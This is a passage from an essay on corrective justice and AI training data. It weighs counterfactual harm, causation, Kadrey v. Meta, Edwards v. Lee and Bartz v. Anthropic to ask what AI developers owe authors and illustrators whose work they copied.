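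Training on open text can also raise objections. Kandpal and colleagues acknowledge that an author who chose an open licence may never have thought about AI training, although most such licences cover uses "whether now known or hereafter devised". Goetze would presumably ask whether somebody who wrote for Wikipedia in 2009 really accepted this use. Many open licences also require credit, and researchers are still working out how to trace a model's output to the texts that influenced it.

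### Would such models have taken the same work?

None of these tests measures whether a client would stop paying a writer, but the composition of the training text gives a rough idea. In the mixture that Kandpal and colleagues used for Comma, one collection of scientific papers makes up 27 per cent, questions and answers from Stack Exchange 13 per cent, and computer code another 13 per cent. Two collections of mostly old books together make up less than 2 per cent, and news makes up 0.04 per cent. A model that learned fiction mainly from novels published before 1929 would presumably compete poorly with someone who writes contemporary romance, though it might compete well with someone who writes software manuals.

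For pictures, the best example is Adobe's image generator Firefly, released in a test version in March 2023. Adobe said it had trained Firefly on its own library of stock pictures, along with openly licensed pictures and pictures out of copyright. However, some contributors to the library complained that they had never knowingly agreed to AI training, and Bloomberg reported in 2024 that other AI generators, including Midjourney, had made about 5 per cent of the training pictures. Still, Firefly shows that a large company could sell an image generator without scraping the whole web.

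Firefly arrived about seven months after Stable Diffusion. If it had been just as good at replacing illustrators, the illustrator who lost 15,000 a year would have lost about 8,750 because the scraped generator came first, and any later losses would have happened anyway. This probably understates the harm from scraping, because Adobe built Firefly after the scraped generators had shown that the technology worked and that people would pay for it. Without them, Adobe might have started later or not at all. Language models trained only on permitted text took longer to catch up. Comma matched Llama 1 more than two years after Meta released it, though nobody had been racing to build Comma.

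The evidence that AI generators reduced the work available to people is stronger than the evidence that generators trained only on permitted material would have reduced it as much. In *Who Is AI Replacing?* (2025), the economists Demirci, Hannane and Zhu analysed job advertisements on a large freelancing platform. They compared the change in advertisements for jobs that AI could easily do with the change for jobs requiring more manual skills, since a general decline in hiring would affect both. Within eight months of ChatGPT's release, advertisements for writing and coding jobs had fallen by 21 per cent relative to those for the more manual jobs. After the release of image generators, advertisements for image creation fell by 17 per cent.

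This design is stronger than a survey because it doesn't depend on freelancers' own views of why they lost work. But it counts advertisements instead of income, and the freelancers may have found some work elsewhere. A bigger limitation here is that the main systems behind these falls were all trained on scraped material. To measure how much the scraping contributed, researchers would have to compare clients who could use only a generator trained on permitted material with clients who could use one trained on scraped material.

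So the sceptic has good evidence that open text could have produced a language model as capable as those of early 2023, some evidence that permitted pictures could have produced a commercial image generator, and hardly any evidence that either would have cost people as much income as the actual models did. It could also be that only part of the harm would have happened anyway. If a permitted generator would have cost the illustrator 9,000 a year instead of 15,000, then the taking cost her 6,000 a year, and the sceptic's argument reduces her claim but doesn't eliminate it.

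### If a rival would have done it

A developer that can't show any of this may say that refusing to use the work would have achieved nothing, because a competitor was about to use it. The British philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this kind of reasoning in "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (1975). One of his examples is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if nobody did this research, but says, correctly, that somebody equally able would otherwise take the job.

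Glover took the argument seriously because he thought consequences matter greatly to what we should do. If the weapons will exist either way, a refusal needs some other purpose, such as influencing colleagues. He discussed a reply he found in Solzhenitsyn, that evil may come into the world, but not through me. Glover was suspicious of this as an absolute principle because a person who follows it may care more about keeping their own hands clean than about what happens to other people.

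But a developer needs more than Glover's scientist does, because the scientist is still deciding what to do, while the developer has already acted and wants to know what it owes. Suppose a man shoots and kills a traveller at noon, and a second gunman is waiting around the corner to shoot him a minute later. On the standard account of harm, the first gunman deprived the traveller of one minute of life, but hardly anyone would conclude that he owes the family compensation for only one minute.

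One reason is that everyone could use the same excuse. If the second gunman had fired first, he could have pointed to the other man. The traveller would then have the least protection when the most people were willing to kill him. Likewise, if five companies are all ready to copy an author's books, each can cite the other four, and the author has no claim against any of them.

The sceptic may reply that we do sometimes reduce compensation because a loss was coming anyway. If I cut down your tree the day before a storm would have flattened it, I have deprived you of only a day of shade and perhaps some firewood. It seems arbitrary to count the storm and ignore the second gunman. I think the cases differ in what the victim would have been left with. If the storm had flattened the tree, you would have had nobody to claim from, but if another trespasser had cut it down, you would have had a claim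 against them. By getting there first, I prevented you from acquiring that claim, so it is fair that you should have one against me instead.

This answer works only where the rival would have wronged the same person. If the rival was going to use permitted material, the author would have lost the income and had no claim, just as with the storm. The developer's argument then depends again on whether permitted material would have been good enough. People who hold the injury-based model also have to explain why the author would have had a claim against the rival, who could in turn have pointed to a third company. They need a rule that other people's wrongs don't count when we work out what the victim would have had, which is a moral rule rather than a fact about what would have happened.

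A rival's readiness to copy work without permission can still count in a developer's favour if the developer did better than the rival would have. For example, a company can reasonably cite its competitor if it entered the market in order to pay authors, knowing that the competitor never would. If it did what the competitor would have done, it has no improvement to point to. It may also have helped create the competition it cites, since every company that copies without permission makes it harder for the others to ask for it.

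### One book among millions

In *Kadrey v. Meta*, thirteen authors, most of them famous for fiction, sued Meta for training its Llama models on their books. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying the Plaintiffs' Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025), Meta first tried to license books from several major publishers, and its head of generative AI discussed spending up to $100 million. Some publishers apparently ignored Meta, and only one made a pricing proposal. The publishers also generally lacked the rights to license books for AI training, which the authors themselves held.

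In October 2022, Meta downloaded Library Genesis, a *shadow library*, which is a website offering free copies of books and articles whether or not they are in copyright. Meta planned to test whether the books were useful for training and, if they were, to license them or similar ones. In spring 2023, after the question reached Mark Zuckerberg, Meta decided to train on the downloaded copies instead. It found that the library contained most of the books it could have licensed from certain publishers, and gave up on licensing. In total, it downloaded at least 666 copies of books by the thirteen authors.

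This history makes a paid licence a fairly plausible baseline, because Meta was willing to pay until it found a way to get the books without paying. Judge Vince Chhabria, who heard the case, thought developers who needed books would find a way to license them. If they used only books out of copyright instead, he wrote, it would show they didn't need the others as badly as they had said. So a developer can't easily argue both that it had to use the authors' books and that it could have done just as well without them.

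Meta also argued that no single book mattered. According to press reports of its filings, one book changed a model's benchmark scores by less than 0.06 per cent, which is too little to distinguish from chance. Chhabria's order does not mention this figure. Even if it is right, hundreds of thousands of books could still have a large effect together. Meta's own staff valued the collection as a whole, and one employee wrote that the "best resources we can think of are definitely books".

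Meta also gave the court evidence about the model's effect on the authors' sales. One of its expert witnesses found no discernible change in sales of their books, or of other books in the training data, shortly after the release of Llama 3. A book can be of no use to a model and still lose sales because of it, or be useful and lose none, so neither effect can be inferred from the other.

The legal question was whether Meta's copying was *fair use*, the American doctrine that permits some copying without permission. Chhabria treated harm to the market for the copied work as the most important consideration, and discussed three ways in which training might cause it:

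- The model might reproduce the books. But neither side's expert could get Llama to produce more than 50 words and punctuation marks from any of them.
- The authors might lose licence fees for AI training. Chhabria refused to count this, because every unlicensed use costs the owner a fee for that use, so counting it would decide every case in the owner's favour.
- People might use the model to write huge numbers of competing books. Chhabria called this *market dilution* and thought it would often be enough to defeat a fair use defence.

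In an ordinary copyright case, a court compares two books, and a vaguely similar book takes few sales from the original. Chhabria argued that language models are different because they can quickly produce millions of competitors. A judge in the same district had just compared this to teaching schoolchildren to write well, but Chhabria thought the comparison was badly mistaken.

Chhabria also wrote that the right baseline is a world in which language models exist but have not learned from copyrighted books. This is also the sceptic's baseline of a generator without the illustrator's pictures, and against it the authors lose only what the copyrighted books added to the model's ability to compete. Chhabria expected a model trained only on books out of copyright to lag significantly behind. The results for Comma partly support him. It was competitive in knowledge and coding, but its training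 text contained few of the books a model would need to learn to write a modern novel.

Chhabria expected dilution to hurt some authors more than others. Readers will probably go on buying Agatha Christie, but machine-written books could prevent the next Agatha Christie from being noticed. He thought romances, spy novels and gardening guides were more exposed than memoirs. This is awkward for corrective justice, because beginners who can't find readers may have had no books for Meta to copy, while famous authors whose books it did copy may lose nothing.

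It also helps explain why the authors lost. Their complaint did not mention dilution. They relied on the other two kinds of harm, and their evidence of dilution was little more than an expert's brief discussion of reports that machine-written books were flooding Amazon. Chhabria wanted to know whether Llama could write such books, whether they competed with these authors' books, and how many sales they took. He also wanted a comparison with a world in which developers couldn't copy the books, and the authors hadn't offered one. He ruled for Meta on the training claim while admitting that the result might be in "significant tension with reality". The decision bound only the thirteen authors, and he made clear that others with better evidence would often win.

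The case has continued on other points. MLex reported that a 2026 order allowed the authors to argue that Meta had helped other people copy their books through BitTorrent, the file-sharing system it used for the downloads. *Kadrey asks Judge Chhabria to certify for interlocutory appeal to 9th Circuit* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026) reports that the authors also asked to appeal early against Judge Chhabria's ruling on the downloading, but did not challenge his finding on dilution. He refused, calling the issue difficult and saying he expected a final judgment in at least one of the Meta cases before long (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *Judge Chhabria denies Kadrey book authors' motion to seek an interlocutory appeal*, 2026).

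Other plaintiffs may now produce the evidence that was missing. PayAuthors' *Judge Chhabria moves the first Meta book-piracy trial up to May 3* (2026) reports that arguments on whether to decide the related cases without a trial are set for 25 February 2027. If the cases survive, the first trial, in a suit by the publisher Entrepreneur Media, begins on 3 May. PayAuthors' *Judge Chhabria rules the publishers' transferred suit against Meta is related* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Chhabria found a class action by Elsevier, Cengage, Hachette and others to be related to *Kadrey*. Academic and educational publishers may find dilution easier to show than well-known novelists did, because readers of a textbook usually care less about who wrote it.

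### Acts that do harm together

Glover also wrote about harms too small to notice. He imagined a hundred armed bandits raiding a village where a hundred people are eating lunch, each from a bowl of a hundred beans. In the first raid, each bandit takes one person's bowl and plainly harms that person. The following week, each bandit takes one bean from every bowl. Nobody can notice the loss of a single bean, so each bandit claims to have harmed no one, but the villagers have again lost their lunch. Glover concluded that we should count each tiny harm as a fraction of a noticeable one, not as zero.

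His colleague at Oxford, Derek Parfit, took a more general approach in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). If two people shoot a third at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him, neither makes any difference to whether he dies. Parfit thought it absurd to conclude that neither does wrong. He argued that an act that harms nobody by itself can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. In his best-known case, a thousand torturers each press a button that imperceptibly increases the pain of each of a thousand victims, and together they leave every victim in agony.

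The numbers in AI can look very similar. Suppose a generator learns from a million pictures, and a million illustrators each lose 15,000 a year. If we divide that loss equally among the pictures, each picture costs an illustrator 0.015 a year, which nobody would notice, but it costs all the illustrators together 15,000 a year.

Parfit's principle is hardly necessary in Meta's case, though, because Meta copied all the books itself. A bandit who took every bean in a village, one at a time, couldn't defend himself by saying that each bean was small. The principle is more useful where several developers each say that the others would have flooded the market anyway. American copyright law already contains a similar principle. Courts consider what would happen to the market if conduct like the defendant's became "unrestricted and widespread", so a developer can't rely entirely on how little harm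 its own copying did.

On Parfit's principle, a group harms people together only if they would have escaped the harm had all its members acted differently. (He also takes the smallest such group, so that people can't be added to it at random.) If every developer had refused to copy without permission, models trained on permitted material might still have taken just as much work away from illustrators and authors. In that case, the developers who copied did not together cause that loss. Parfit can answer the objections that a rival would have done it and that one book made no difference, but he has no answer to a sceptic who can show that permitted material would have been enough to cause the same harm.

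His principle also doesn't determine how much each member of the group owes. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the Supreme Court of California let a woman sue several makers of a drug that had injured her, although she couldn't tell which of them had made the pills her mother took. The court based each manufacturer's liability on its share of the market. A similar rule for AI would at least stop developers from avoiding liability by blaming each other.

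### What counts as a cause

All these arguments depend on what counts as causing a loss. The usual test in everyday disputes is the *but-for* test, under which an act causes an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. This test fails in cases of overdetermination, such as Parfit's gunmen, where it implies that neither gunman caused the death.

The American legal scholar Richard Wright proposed an alternative, usually called the NESS test, for *necessary element of a sufficient set*. An act is a cause if it belongs to a set of conditions that was enough to produce the outcome but would not have been enough without that act. The first gunman's bullet, together with other conditions such as the traveller's position, was enough to kill the traveller, and those other conditions would not have been enough without the bullet. The same is true of the second gunman's bullet, so both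 gunmen caused the death. If the second gunman was only waiting around the corner, he is not a cause, because he never fired.

Suppose an image generator needs a million training pictures to compete with illustrators, and the developer has five million. Under the but-for test, no single picture is a cause of the illustrators' lost work, because the other 4,999,999 would have been enough. But each of the five million is a cause under the NESS test. Any picture can be grouped with exactly 999,999 others to form a set that is enough, given the computers and the customers, and that would be one short without it.

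Lambrecht objects to basing claims for redress on either test. The old injustices he writes about often fail the but-for test. A descendant of enslaved people may be worse off today, but later laws or policies might have left her just as badly off without slavery. So even if we knew everything about the past, slavery might not pass the but-for test for her present disadvantage.

The NESS test avoids this problem, but Lambrecht argues that it makes people responsible for far too much. In one example, a thief takes a bicycle. The victim catches a cold on the bus and gives it to a colleague, who cancels a holiday in the Bahamas. The resort owner loses the booking and takes it out on his partner. The theft is part of a set of conditions that was enough to produce all this, but the thief surely doesn't owe the resort owner or his partner anything.

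One could limit redress to the person who was wronged. Lambrecht therefore gives a second example, in which someone trespasses by parking across a neighbour's driveway. The neighbour has to take the bus, and a terrorist attack on it leaves her disabled. The trespasser wronged her, and the trespass helped to cause her injuries, but it seems wrong to make the trespasser pay for them.

Lawyers usually answer such examples by saying that people are generally responsible only for the kinds of harm that they could have foreseen, or that made the act dangerous in the first place. Terrorism isn't the reason we forbid people to block driveways. I think this is a good answer, and it makes Lambrecht's examples less of a threat to an author's claim, because a program that writes books can be expected to compete with people who write them. But foreseeability alone can't repair the NESS test. If a scraped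 picture is a cause of an illustrator's whole loss, that is true whether she had one picture in the training data or ten thousand, and it would be odd if she could claim the full 15,000 in both cases.

On the wrong-based model, which Lambrecht prefers, these doubts about causation don't defeat the authors' claim against Meta. If copying the books wronged the authors for the reasons Goetze gives, causation affects only how much Meta owes them.

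Authors who rely on market dilution can't avoid the problem this way. Lambrecht notes that in his cases we already know the act was wrong, whereas in cases like Parfit's, part of the dispute is whether contributing to the harm is what makes the act wrong. The authors' case is like Parfit's under Chhabria's theory, which holds that copying their books for training is unlawful largely because of its effect on the market. Until they can show that the copying made a difference to the market, they haven't shown that Meta wronged them.

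## The Great Onyx Cave: gain from a taking that cost its owner nothing

The authors who sued Meta lost largely because they couldn't show that the copying had reduced their sales. But courts have sometimes made a wrongdoer pay someone who plainly lost nothing. The best-known example is *Edwards v. Lee's Administrator*, decided by the Kentucky Court of Appeals in 1936. It is one of the precedents the U.S. Supreme Court relied on in its ruling on disgorgement.

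### How Lee's estate came to a third

L.P. Edwards discovered a cave under land that he and his wife owned, and named it the Great Onyx Cave. The already famous Mammoth Cave was only three miles away. Edwards put up signs, paid people to stand along the highways and persuade travellers to visit, widened the paths and built a hotel near the entrance. When officials later tried to acquire the cave for a national park, a jury valued it at $396,000.

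Part of the cave ran under the land of a neighbour, F.P. Lee, who sued in 1928. Edwards opposed even a survey to show how much of the cave was Lee's, but the Kentucky Court of Appeals allowed it in *Edwards v. Sims* (1929), with one judge dissenting. Lee died before the last appeal, and his estate continued the claim.

Edwards argued that Lee had owned only a hole in the ground, about 360 feet down, which he could enter only through Edwards's land. Nobody except Edwards could have rented it. The tours hadn't damaged it or pushed Lee out, since he had never been able to get in. On this argument, Lee's estate should receive only *nominal damages*, which *A Legal Risk Taxonomy for Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Atkinson and Morrison, 2024) defines as an award recognising a legal wrong that caused no actual harm.

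The judges accepted that courts usually charge a trespasser on land a reasonable rent. But they thought rent was only a convenient estimate of what the trespasser had gained, and nobody could put a rent on Lee's part of the cave. They thought the case was closer to those about trade names and trade secrets. Using another firm's trade name, unlike stealing its timber, may cause no tangible loss, and in those cases courts make the user hand over the profit instead. Edwards had trespassed knowingly, and the judges held that he owed the net profits from using Lee's part.

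To find that share, the trial judge compared lengths. Edwards had shown visitors 6,449.88 feet of cave, of which 2,048.60 feet, or 31.8 per cent, were Lee's. The judge rounded this to a third. He also considered what visitors came to see. Of the 31 sights that Edwards advertised, 12 were on Lee's side, including an underground river that several witnesses thought one of the cave's best features. The judge left out the hotel's profits.

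Suppose the tours take in $20,000 in a year and cost $8,000 to run. The net profit is $12,000, and Lee's third is $4,000. Lee's side had asked for a share of the gross takings, which would have come to $6,667, more than half of the net profit.

The award covered 1925 to 1930, because nobody had proved the profits for the previous two years. The appeal judges reduced the figure for 1930 because Edwards had stopped showing the whole cave that year. That left net profits of 70,844 dollars for the six years. The court awarded a third of this, 23,615 dollars, plus interest at 6 per cent.

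The court divided the profits according to what each part of the cave contributed to the tour. On that method it doesn't matter what Edwards would have earned if he had turned his visitors round at the boundary, and the judges did not try to work it out. A sceptic who says that the taking made no difference would have wanted to know whether most of the visitors would have come anyway or whether they came to see the river.

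### Why it was a wrong at all

The legal philosopher Arthur Ripstein gives an example in which even less is at stake. While you are out, a stranger picks the lock on your house without damaging it, spreads his own sheets over yours and sleeps in your bed, and you never find out. Lambrecht cites the example as a famous case of harmless wrongdoing.

Most people think the stranger wronged you. Ripstein's explanation is that if a house is yours, you decide what people may use it for. By using it for his own purpose, the stranger took that decision away from you, even if he left the bed tidy. Ripstein gets this idea from Kant, who thought a person is free when she alone decides what purposes her body and belongings serve. Someone breaches a right of this kind by taking control away from the person who holds it, and damage is only one sign that this has happened.

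What remains to be repaired is less obvious. Law students learn that damages should make it as if the wrong had never happened, which money clearly can't do. *As if it had never happened* (Ripstein, 2007) begins with this puzzle and an old saying that "the injured right lives on in a claim for damages". Ripstein thinks your right to control your bed doesn't end when a stranger gets into it, and that your claim to a remedy is the same right in the form it takes after the breach.

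John Gardner, who taught legal philosophy at Oxford, reached a similar conclusion by thinking about reasons instead of rights. In *What is Tort Law For?* (2011), he borrows an example from Neil MacCormick. A father promises to take his children to the beach today, but has to spend the day helping a student in serious trouble. He is right to break the promise, and once the day is over he can no longer keep it. But he now ought to take the children to the beach the next day, or to the ice rink if it rains all week.

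Gardner points out that an obligation is either performed or not, while people can act on a reason more or less fully. The father's obligation to go today is gone, but one reason for it was to spare the children disappointment, and he can still do something about that. Similarly, a passenger who should have paid the bus fare in advance can still send the money afterwards, because part of the point of paying in advance was that the bus company should get paid. Gardner's *continuity thesis* is that the reasons behind a duty survive its breach and become reasons to do the next best thing. Usually something is left that nobody can put right, and Gardner thinks regret is then the proper response.

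The next best thing depends on why the duty existed. If Edwards had to stay out of Lee's part of the cave so that Lee could set the terms on which people entered, then Edwards should now stop and pay a price that Lee might reasonably have asked. Gardner's thesis alone doesn't establish that this price is a third of the profits. We also need an account of what Lee owned.

Weinrib, a leading theorist of corrective justice, argues in *Restitutionary Damages as Corrective Justice* (2000) that the justification for a remedy must explain both why this defendant pays and why this plaintiff receives the money. The principle that nobody should profit from his own wrong, which the Kentucky judges relied on, explains only why the defendant pays, since Edwards could have satisfied it by giving the profits to a hospital.

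Weinrib argues that owning a thing includes owning the opportunity to gain from it. When Edwards sold tours of Lee's part, he made money from an opportunity that belonged to Lee, so the money belonged to Lee, even though Lee could never have sold those tours himself. Similarly, if a thief sells your bicycle to a collector at twice the market price, you can claim the whole price, even if you would never have met the collector.

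This account doesn't apply to every wrongful gain. Weinrib imagines a factory whose fumes cause its neighbours discomfort valued at less than the price of the filter that would have prevented it. The factory owes them for the discomfort but may keep what it saved on the filter, because they had a right to be free of the fumes, not a right to the filter. Victims can claim a wrongdoer's gains only where the right he breached was a right to those gains. For Weinrib, that means property and a few relationships resembling it, such as a trustee's relationship with the person whose money he manages.

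### Whether Lee deserved the money

Edwards seems to have owed Lee more than an apology and a dollar for wronging him. Those seem about right for the man in the bed, who gained only a nap. But suppose he had let your bedroom to tourists at 100 a night every time you went away. Few people would say a dollar was enough, though you would have lost no more than before. A token payment would also mean that the less an owner can do with her property, the more freely other people may use it. Edwards could have run tours through Lee's part of the cave for years at almost no cost, until a court stopped him, because Lee couldn't get in.

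Lee may also have lost something, because only he could give Edwards permission and he might have charged for it. Robert Sharpe and S.M. Waddams, whom Weinrib cites, argue that awards of this kind compensate owners for the lost chance to bargain. On this view, even someone who believes that redress is only for losses could accept Lee's claim. But Lee might have asked for much more than a third, or refused out of spite, so the lost bargain has no definite price. And if an owner would never have sold, it isn't clear that he lost a bargain at all.

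The award makes better sense as the return of something that belonged to Lee than as a way to discourage trespass. Another objection is that courts take profits as a deterrent, which is sensible policy but has nothing to do with justice between Edwards and Lee. But the award was a poor deterrent. If a year's use of Lee's part is worth 4,000 to Edwards, and Lee has an even chance of finding out and suing, then having to give up the 4,000 costs Edwards only 2,000 on average, and trespassing still pays. To deter him, a court would have to demand more than 8,000.

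Weinrib's own account is more vulnerable on the question of what property includes, because corrective justice can return people's property to them but can't settle that question by itself. Hanoch Dagan, whose *The Distributive Foundation of Corrective Justice* is a reply to Weinrib, connects these remedies with the social values that ownership serves. In the cave case, Judge Thomas agreed with the result but thought that the landowners above should own the whole cave jointly, because otherwise each could wall off a piece and ruin it for everybody. The old maxim said that whoever owns the soil owns everything from the sky to the depths, and Thomas noted that courts had already stopped applying it to the sky so that aeroplanes could fly. They evidently decided that landowners were not entitled to the gains from flights over their land.

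Edwards could also say that he had done all the work, since he found the cave, made the paths and brought in the visitors. The award partly allows for this, because he kept his expenses, two thirds of the profit and everything the hotel earned. But Lee's third still includes some of what Edwards's talent for advertising earned. If Edwards's own unpaid work was worth 3,000 of the 12,000, a fairer share for Lee would be a third of the remaining 9,000, or 3,000 instead of 4,000.

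Weinrib mentions an English judge who said that someone who infringed copyright innocently should get a liberal allowance for skill and labour. Weinrib would deny that allowance to deliberate infringers. A deliberate trespasser acts as if another person's rights didn't matter, and so can hardly demand fair treatment for the expense of ignoring them, whereas an innocent one only mistakes where those rights end. On this reasoning, it is a little odd that the court let Edwards, a deliberate trespasser, deduct his expenses. Gordley, in *The Purpose of Awarding Restitutionary Damages*, thinks that whether the taker acted deliberately should normally make no difference. An AI developer who honestly believes that training is fair use is closer to Weinrib's innocent trespasser, though that is harder to say of one who knowingly downloads from a pirate library.

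### When the taking was justified

Edwards had no excuse for the taking, but AI developers often say they have one, because their systems will help doctors, scientists and nearly everyone else. They may still have to pay even if they are right.

The American philosopher Joel Feinberg imagined a hiker caught in a mountain blizzard. She breaks into a locked cabin, eats the owner's food and burns his furniture to keep warm. Nobody would blame her, but Feinberg thought it equally clear that she owes the owner for the food and the furniture.

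The Minnesota Supreme Court's *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transp. Co.* (1910) concerned a similar emergency. In November 1905, the steamship *Reynolds* was unloading at a dock in Duluth when a storm came up. By the time the crew had finished, the wind had reached 50 miles an hour and no tug would come out. The crew kept the ship tied up and replaced the ropes as they wore through, sometimes with thicker ones. The waves threw the ship against the dock all night and did $500 in damage.

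The judges agreed that the captain had done the right thing, and that casting off would have been reckless. They still made the shipowner pay, because the crew had deliberately saved the ship at the expense of the dock. They observed that a starving man may take food without guilt but should pay for it when he can. If the storm had driven a disabled ship into the dock, the shipowner would have owed nothing.

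Two judges dissented. They thought that anyone who builds a dock and contracts with ships accepts the risk of storms, and that it was strange for liability to depend on whether the crew had changed the ropes. That is a reasonable criticism of how the majority drew the line, but it is less persuasive as an argument against compensating the cabin owner, who had no contract with the hiker and accepted no risk.

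A person can owe redress even for doing the right thing. Winterbottom (2012), in *Corrective Justice, Harm, and Reparations for Historical Injustice*, follows Gardner in saying that someone can breach a duty without acting wrongly all things considered. The father who missed the beach is an example. Gardner also allows that some acts are wrong only if the person fails to make up for them afterwards. For example, burning a stranger's chairs to stay alive becomes wrong if you could pay for them and don't.

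Not every justified interference with a right leads to payment, however. Schauer (2022) points out an anomaly in American law. The government compensates landowners when it rightly takes their land for a road or a hospital, but it rarely compensates people when it rightly overrides their other rights, such as freedom of speech. So the cabin and dock cases may show more about property than about rights in general. They support an artist who complains that training violates her dignity less than one who says that the pictures are her property.

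The payment in these cases also differs from the one in Kentucky. The shipowner paid for the damage to the dock, but nobody suggested that he owed part of the value of the ship he had saved. If the hiker had only slept on the floor and left everything as she found it, she might owe the owner a note of thanks and perhaps the price of a night's lodging, but surely not a share of her later earnings. A taker with a good justification seems to owe the owner for any losses but can keep the gains.

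A developer that cites the benefits of AI in its defence can therefore argue, at most, that it may use work without permission if it pays for it. Even that is doubtful, because the hiker couldn't ask the cabin's owner, whereas Meta was already asking publishers when it turned to the free copies. If the justification does succeed, the illustrator can claim only her loss, which may be no more than the licence fee of 50.

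### What a developer gained by not asking

Atkinson and Morrison counted the legal claims in 29 lawsuits against AI developers, and *unjust enrichment* was among the seven most frequent. It broadly means keeping a benefit at someone else's expense without a good reason. It can also cover cases where nobody has done wrong, as when a bank pays money into your account by mistake and you have to return it. *Weinrib on Unjust Enrichment* argues that Weinrib can't explain such cases, because he bases liability on wrongdoing. An artist who can't prove a wrong might hope to claim unjust enrichment instead, but she can't point to a loss like the bank's.

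Suppose the developer did wrong her. Its most obvious gain is the licence fees it avoided. In *Phillips v. Homfray* (1883), an English court held that miners who had secretly carried minerals through a neighbour's underground passages had not been enriched, because they had only saved the charge for using them. Weinrib reports that scholars now universally reject this reasoning. Avoiding a bill for 50 million leaves a company as much better off as receiving 50 million would.

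Judge Chhabria's refusal to count lost fees concerned only whether Meta's training was lawful. It doesn't prevent anyone who has established a wrong on other grounds from using the fee to measure it.

But the owner isn't entitled to everything that a taker saves. In a case from Washington State, a firm took a neighbour's egg-washing machine out of storage and used it without asking. The owner then offered to sell it for 600 dollars. The court awarded him 900, based on what the firm would have spent on washing the eggs by hand. Weinrib thinks this was a mistake, because the owner had a right to his machine but not to hand-washed eggs. The firm owed him the value of using the machine, roughly what it would have cost to rent. Similarly, a developer that would otherwise have commissioned a million new pictures doesn't owe the illustrators what those commissions would have cost.

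Weinrib adds that the machine would have been worth more to a firm with no alternative. This gives a way to value the time that a developer saved. Suppose an image generator earns 300 million a year before licence fees. If the developer had licensed the work, it would have launched a year later and paid 50 to each of a million illustrators. Scraping saved it 50 million in fees and gained it an extra year's profit of 300 million. Permission to start at once would have been worth up to 350 million to the developer, or 350 per illustrator. A fair price for immediate use lies between 50 and 350 per illustrator.

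The Kentucky method gives a larger sum. If a judge attributed a third of the profits to the pictures, the illustrators would share 100 million a year for as long as the generator ran, and in ten years each would receive 1,000. The payments would continue after the date when a licensed generator would have appeared, just as Lee's estate received a third of the profits regardless of what a shorter tour would have earned. An American court might well stop the payments earlier, since the Supreme Court requires a causal connection between the profits and the wrong. All these sums are tiny beside the 15,000 that the illustrator lost in the first year, because a developer's profits are spread over everyone whose work it used.

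A developer that is still losing money also has no net profit to divide, though it has saved the fees. The parties can avoid the problem by agreeing on a fixed sum, as Anthropic did with writers whose books had been pirated, or on shares in the company, as one face recognition firm did. A generator's profits are also much harder to divide than those of a tour. A surveyor can measure a cave, and only Lee had that river, but a developer could have replaced almost any single picture with another.

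The comparison with the cave is weakest on exclusion. Two people can't both have the final say over who walks through a passage, so whenever Edwards led a tour into Lee's part, he made a decision that was Lee's to make. When a developer copies a picture, the illustrator can still sell it, change it or license it to another developer. Although the tours didn't get in Lee's way, landowners have broad rights to keep people out because people on the same land generally do get in each other's way. That reason doesn't apply to copies, so someone who believes an artist owns the gains from every use of her pictures needs a different one.

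The trade names that the Kentucky judges relied on are more like pictures in this respect, since many shops can use the same name. But the owner of a trade name has a claim only against certain uses, mainly those that mislead customers. A shopkeeper who studies a rival's name to learn what makes a good one owes the rival nothing, however much he profits. If Goetze is right about theft of labour, training is one of the uses that artists may control, and the developer has kept money that it owed them. If Shoemaker is right, the developer saved money but owed the artists none of it, like someone who borrows a novel from a library instead of buying it.

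## Anthropic and the pirated books: what the payment was for

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, once gave a court much the same excuse as that library borrower. It had downloaded millions of books from pirate websites, and three authors had sued. Anthropic argued that it could have borrowed the books from a library or bought them second-hand, and that the authors would have received nothing either way. This was more than speculation, because it later did buy millions of printed books, many of them used, and scanned them for the same purpose. In most disputes over training data, nobody knows what the developer would have done if it had kept to lawful sources. Anthropic had switched to a lawful source, and it still agreed to pay about $3,000 a book for the pirated copies.

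### How Anthropic got its books

*Order on Fair Use* (2025), Judge William Alsup's main ruling in *Bartz v. Anthropic* in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes how Anthropic acquired the pirated books. Early in 2021, Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann downloaded Books3, a collection of 196,640 pirated books. That June he downloaded at least five million copies from Library Genesis, the shadow library that Meta also used. In July 2022, the company took at least two million more from another shadow library, the Pirate Library Mirror. These figures count copies, including many duplicates. For example, Anthropic had five copies of *The Herd*, a thriller by Andrea Bartz, one of the three authors who sued.

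Anthropic could have bought books from the start, but wanted to avoid what its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the "legal/practice/business slog". It later became less keen on training with pirated books "for legal reasons", though it kept them. In February 2024, it hired Tom Turvey, who had worked on Google's book-scanning project, to obtain "all the books in the world". Turvey sent an email or two to major publishers about licences and let the conversations lapse. His team then bought printed books in bulk. Contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw away the paper. The purchases included all nine books in the lawsuit.

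### Alsup's ruling

Alsup treated the training, the scanning and the pirated library as separate uses of the books. He held that training was fair use because it was "spectacularly" transformative, meaning that Anthropic used the books for a very different purpose from reading them. The authors feared a flood of competing books, and he replied with the comparison to schoolchildren that Judge Chhabria attacked two days later in the Meta case. He also held that scanning was fair use, since Anthropic had bought each printed book and replaced it with a single digital copy.

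Alsup ruled that keeping a permanent library of pirated books was not fair use. He found that the downloads replaced purchases "copy for copy", and that Anthropic had kept books even after deciding never to train on them. Anthropic argued that one lost sale was too small to matter. In response, Alsup considered what would happen if everyone could do the same, and quoted Anthropic's lawyer, who had conceded that letting researchers take any textbook they wanted "would destroy the academic publishing market".

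He answered the argument about libraries and second-hand books by saying that "Anthropic did not do those things". He also wrote that Anthropic's later purchase of a book it had stolen "will not absolve it of liability for the theft", but might affect how much it had to pay. The lawful alternative counts only in setting the amount, which is close to Lambrecht's distinction between what creates a claim and what the claim is worth.

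Alsup could have said more about why the alternative of buying used books is no defence. Someone who sneaks into a cinema still has to pay, even if a friend would have given them a spare ticket. The cinema had sold that ticket, and only one person could have used it. Similarly, a second-hand book has already earned its author a royalty, and whoever sells it no longer has it. If Anthropic buys and destroys many used books, some readers who would have bought them may have to buy new ones. A pirate site, by contrast, can supply any number of copies of a book that was bought only once.

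### What a lawful copy would have paid

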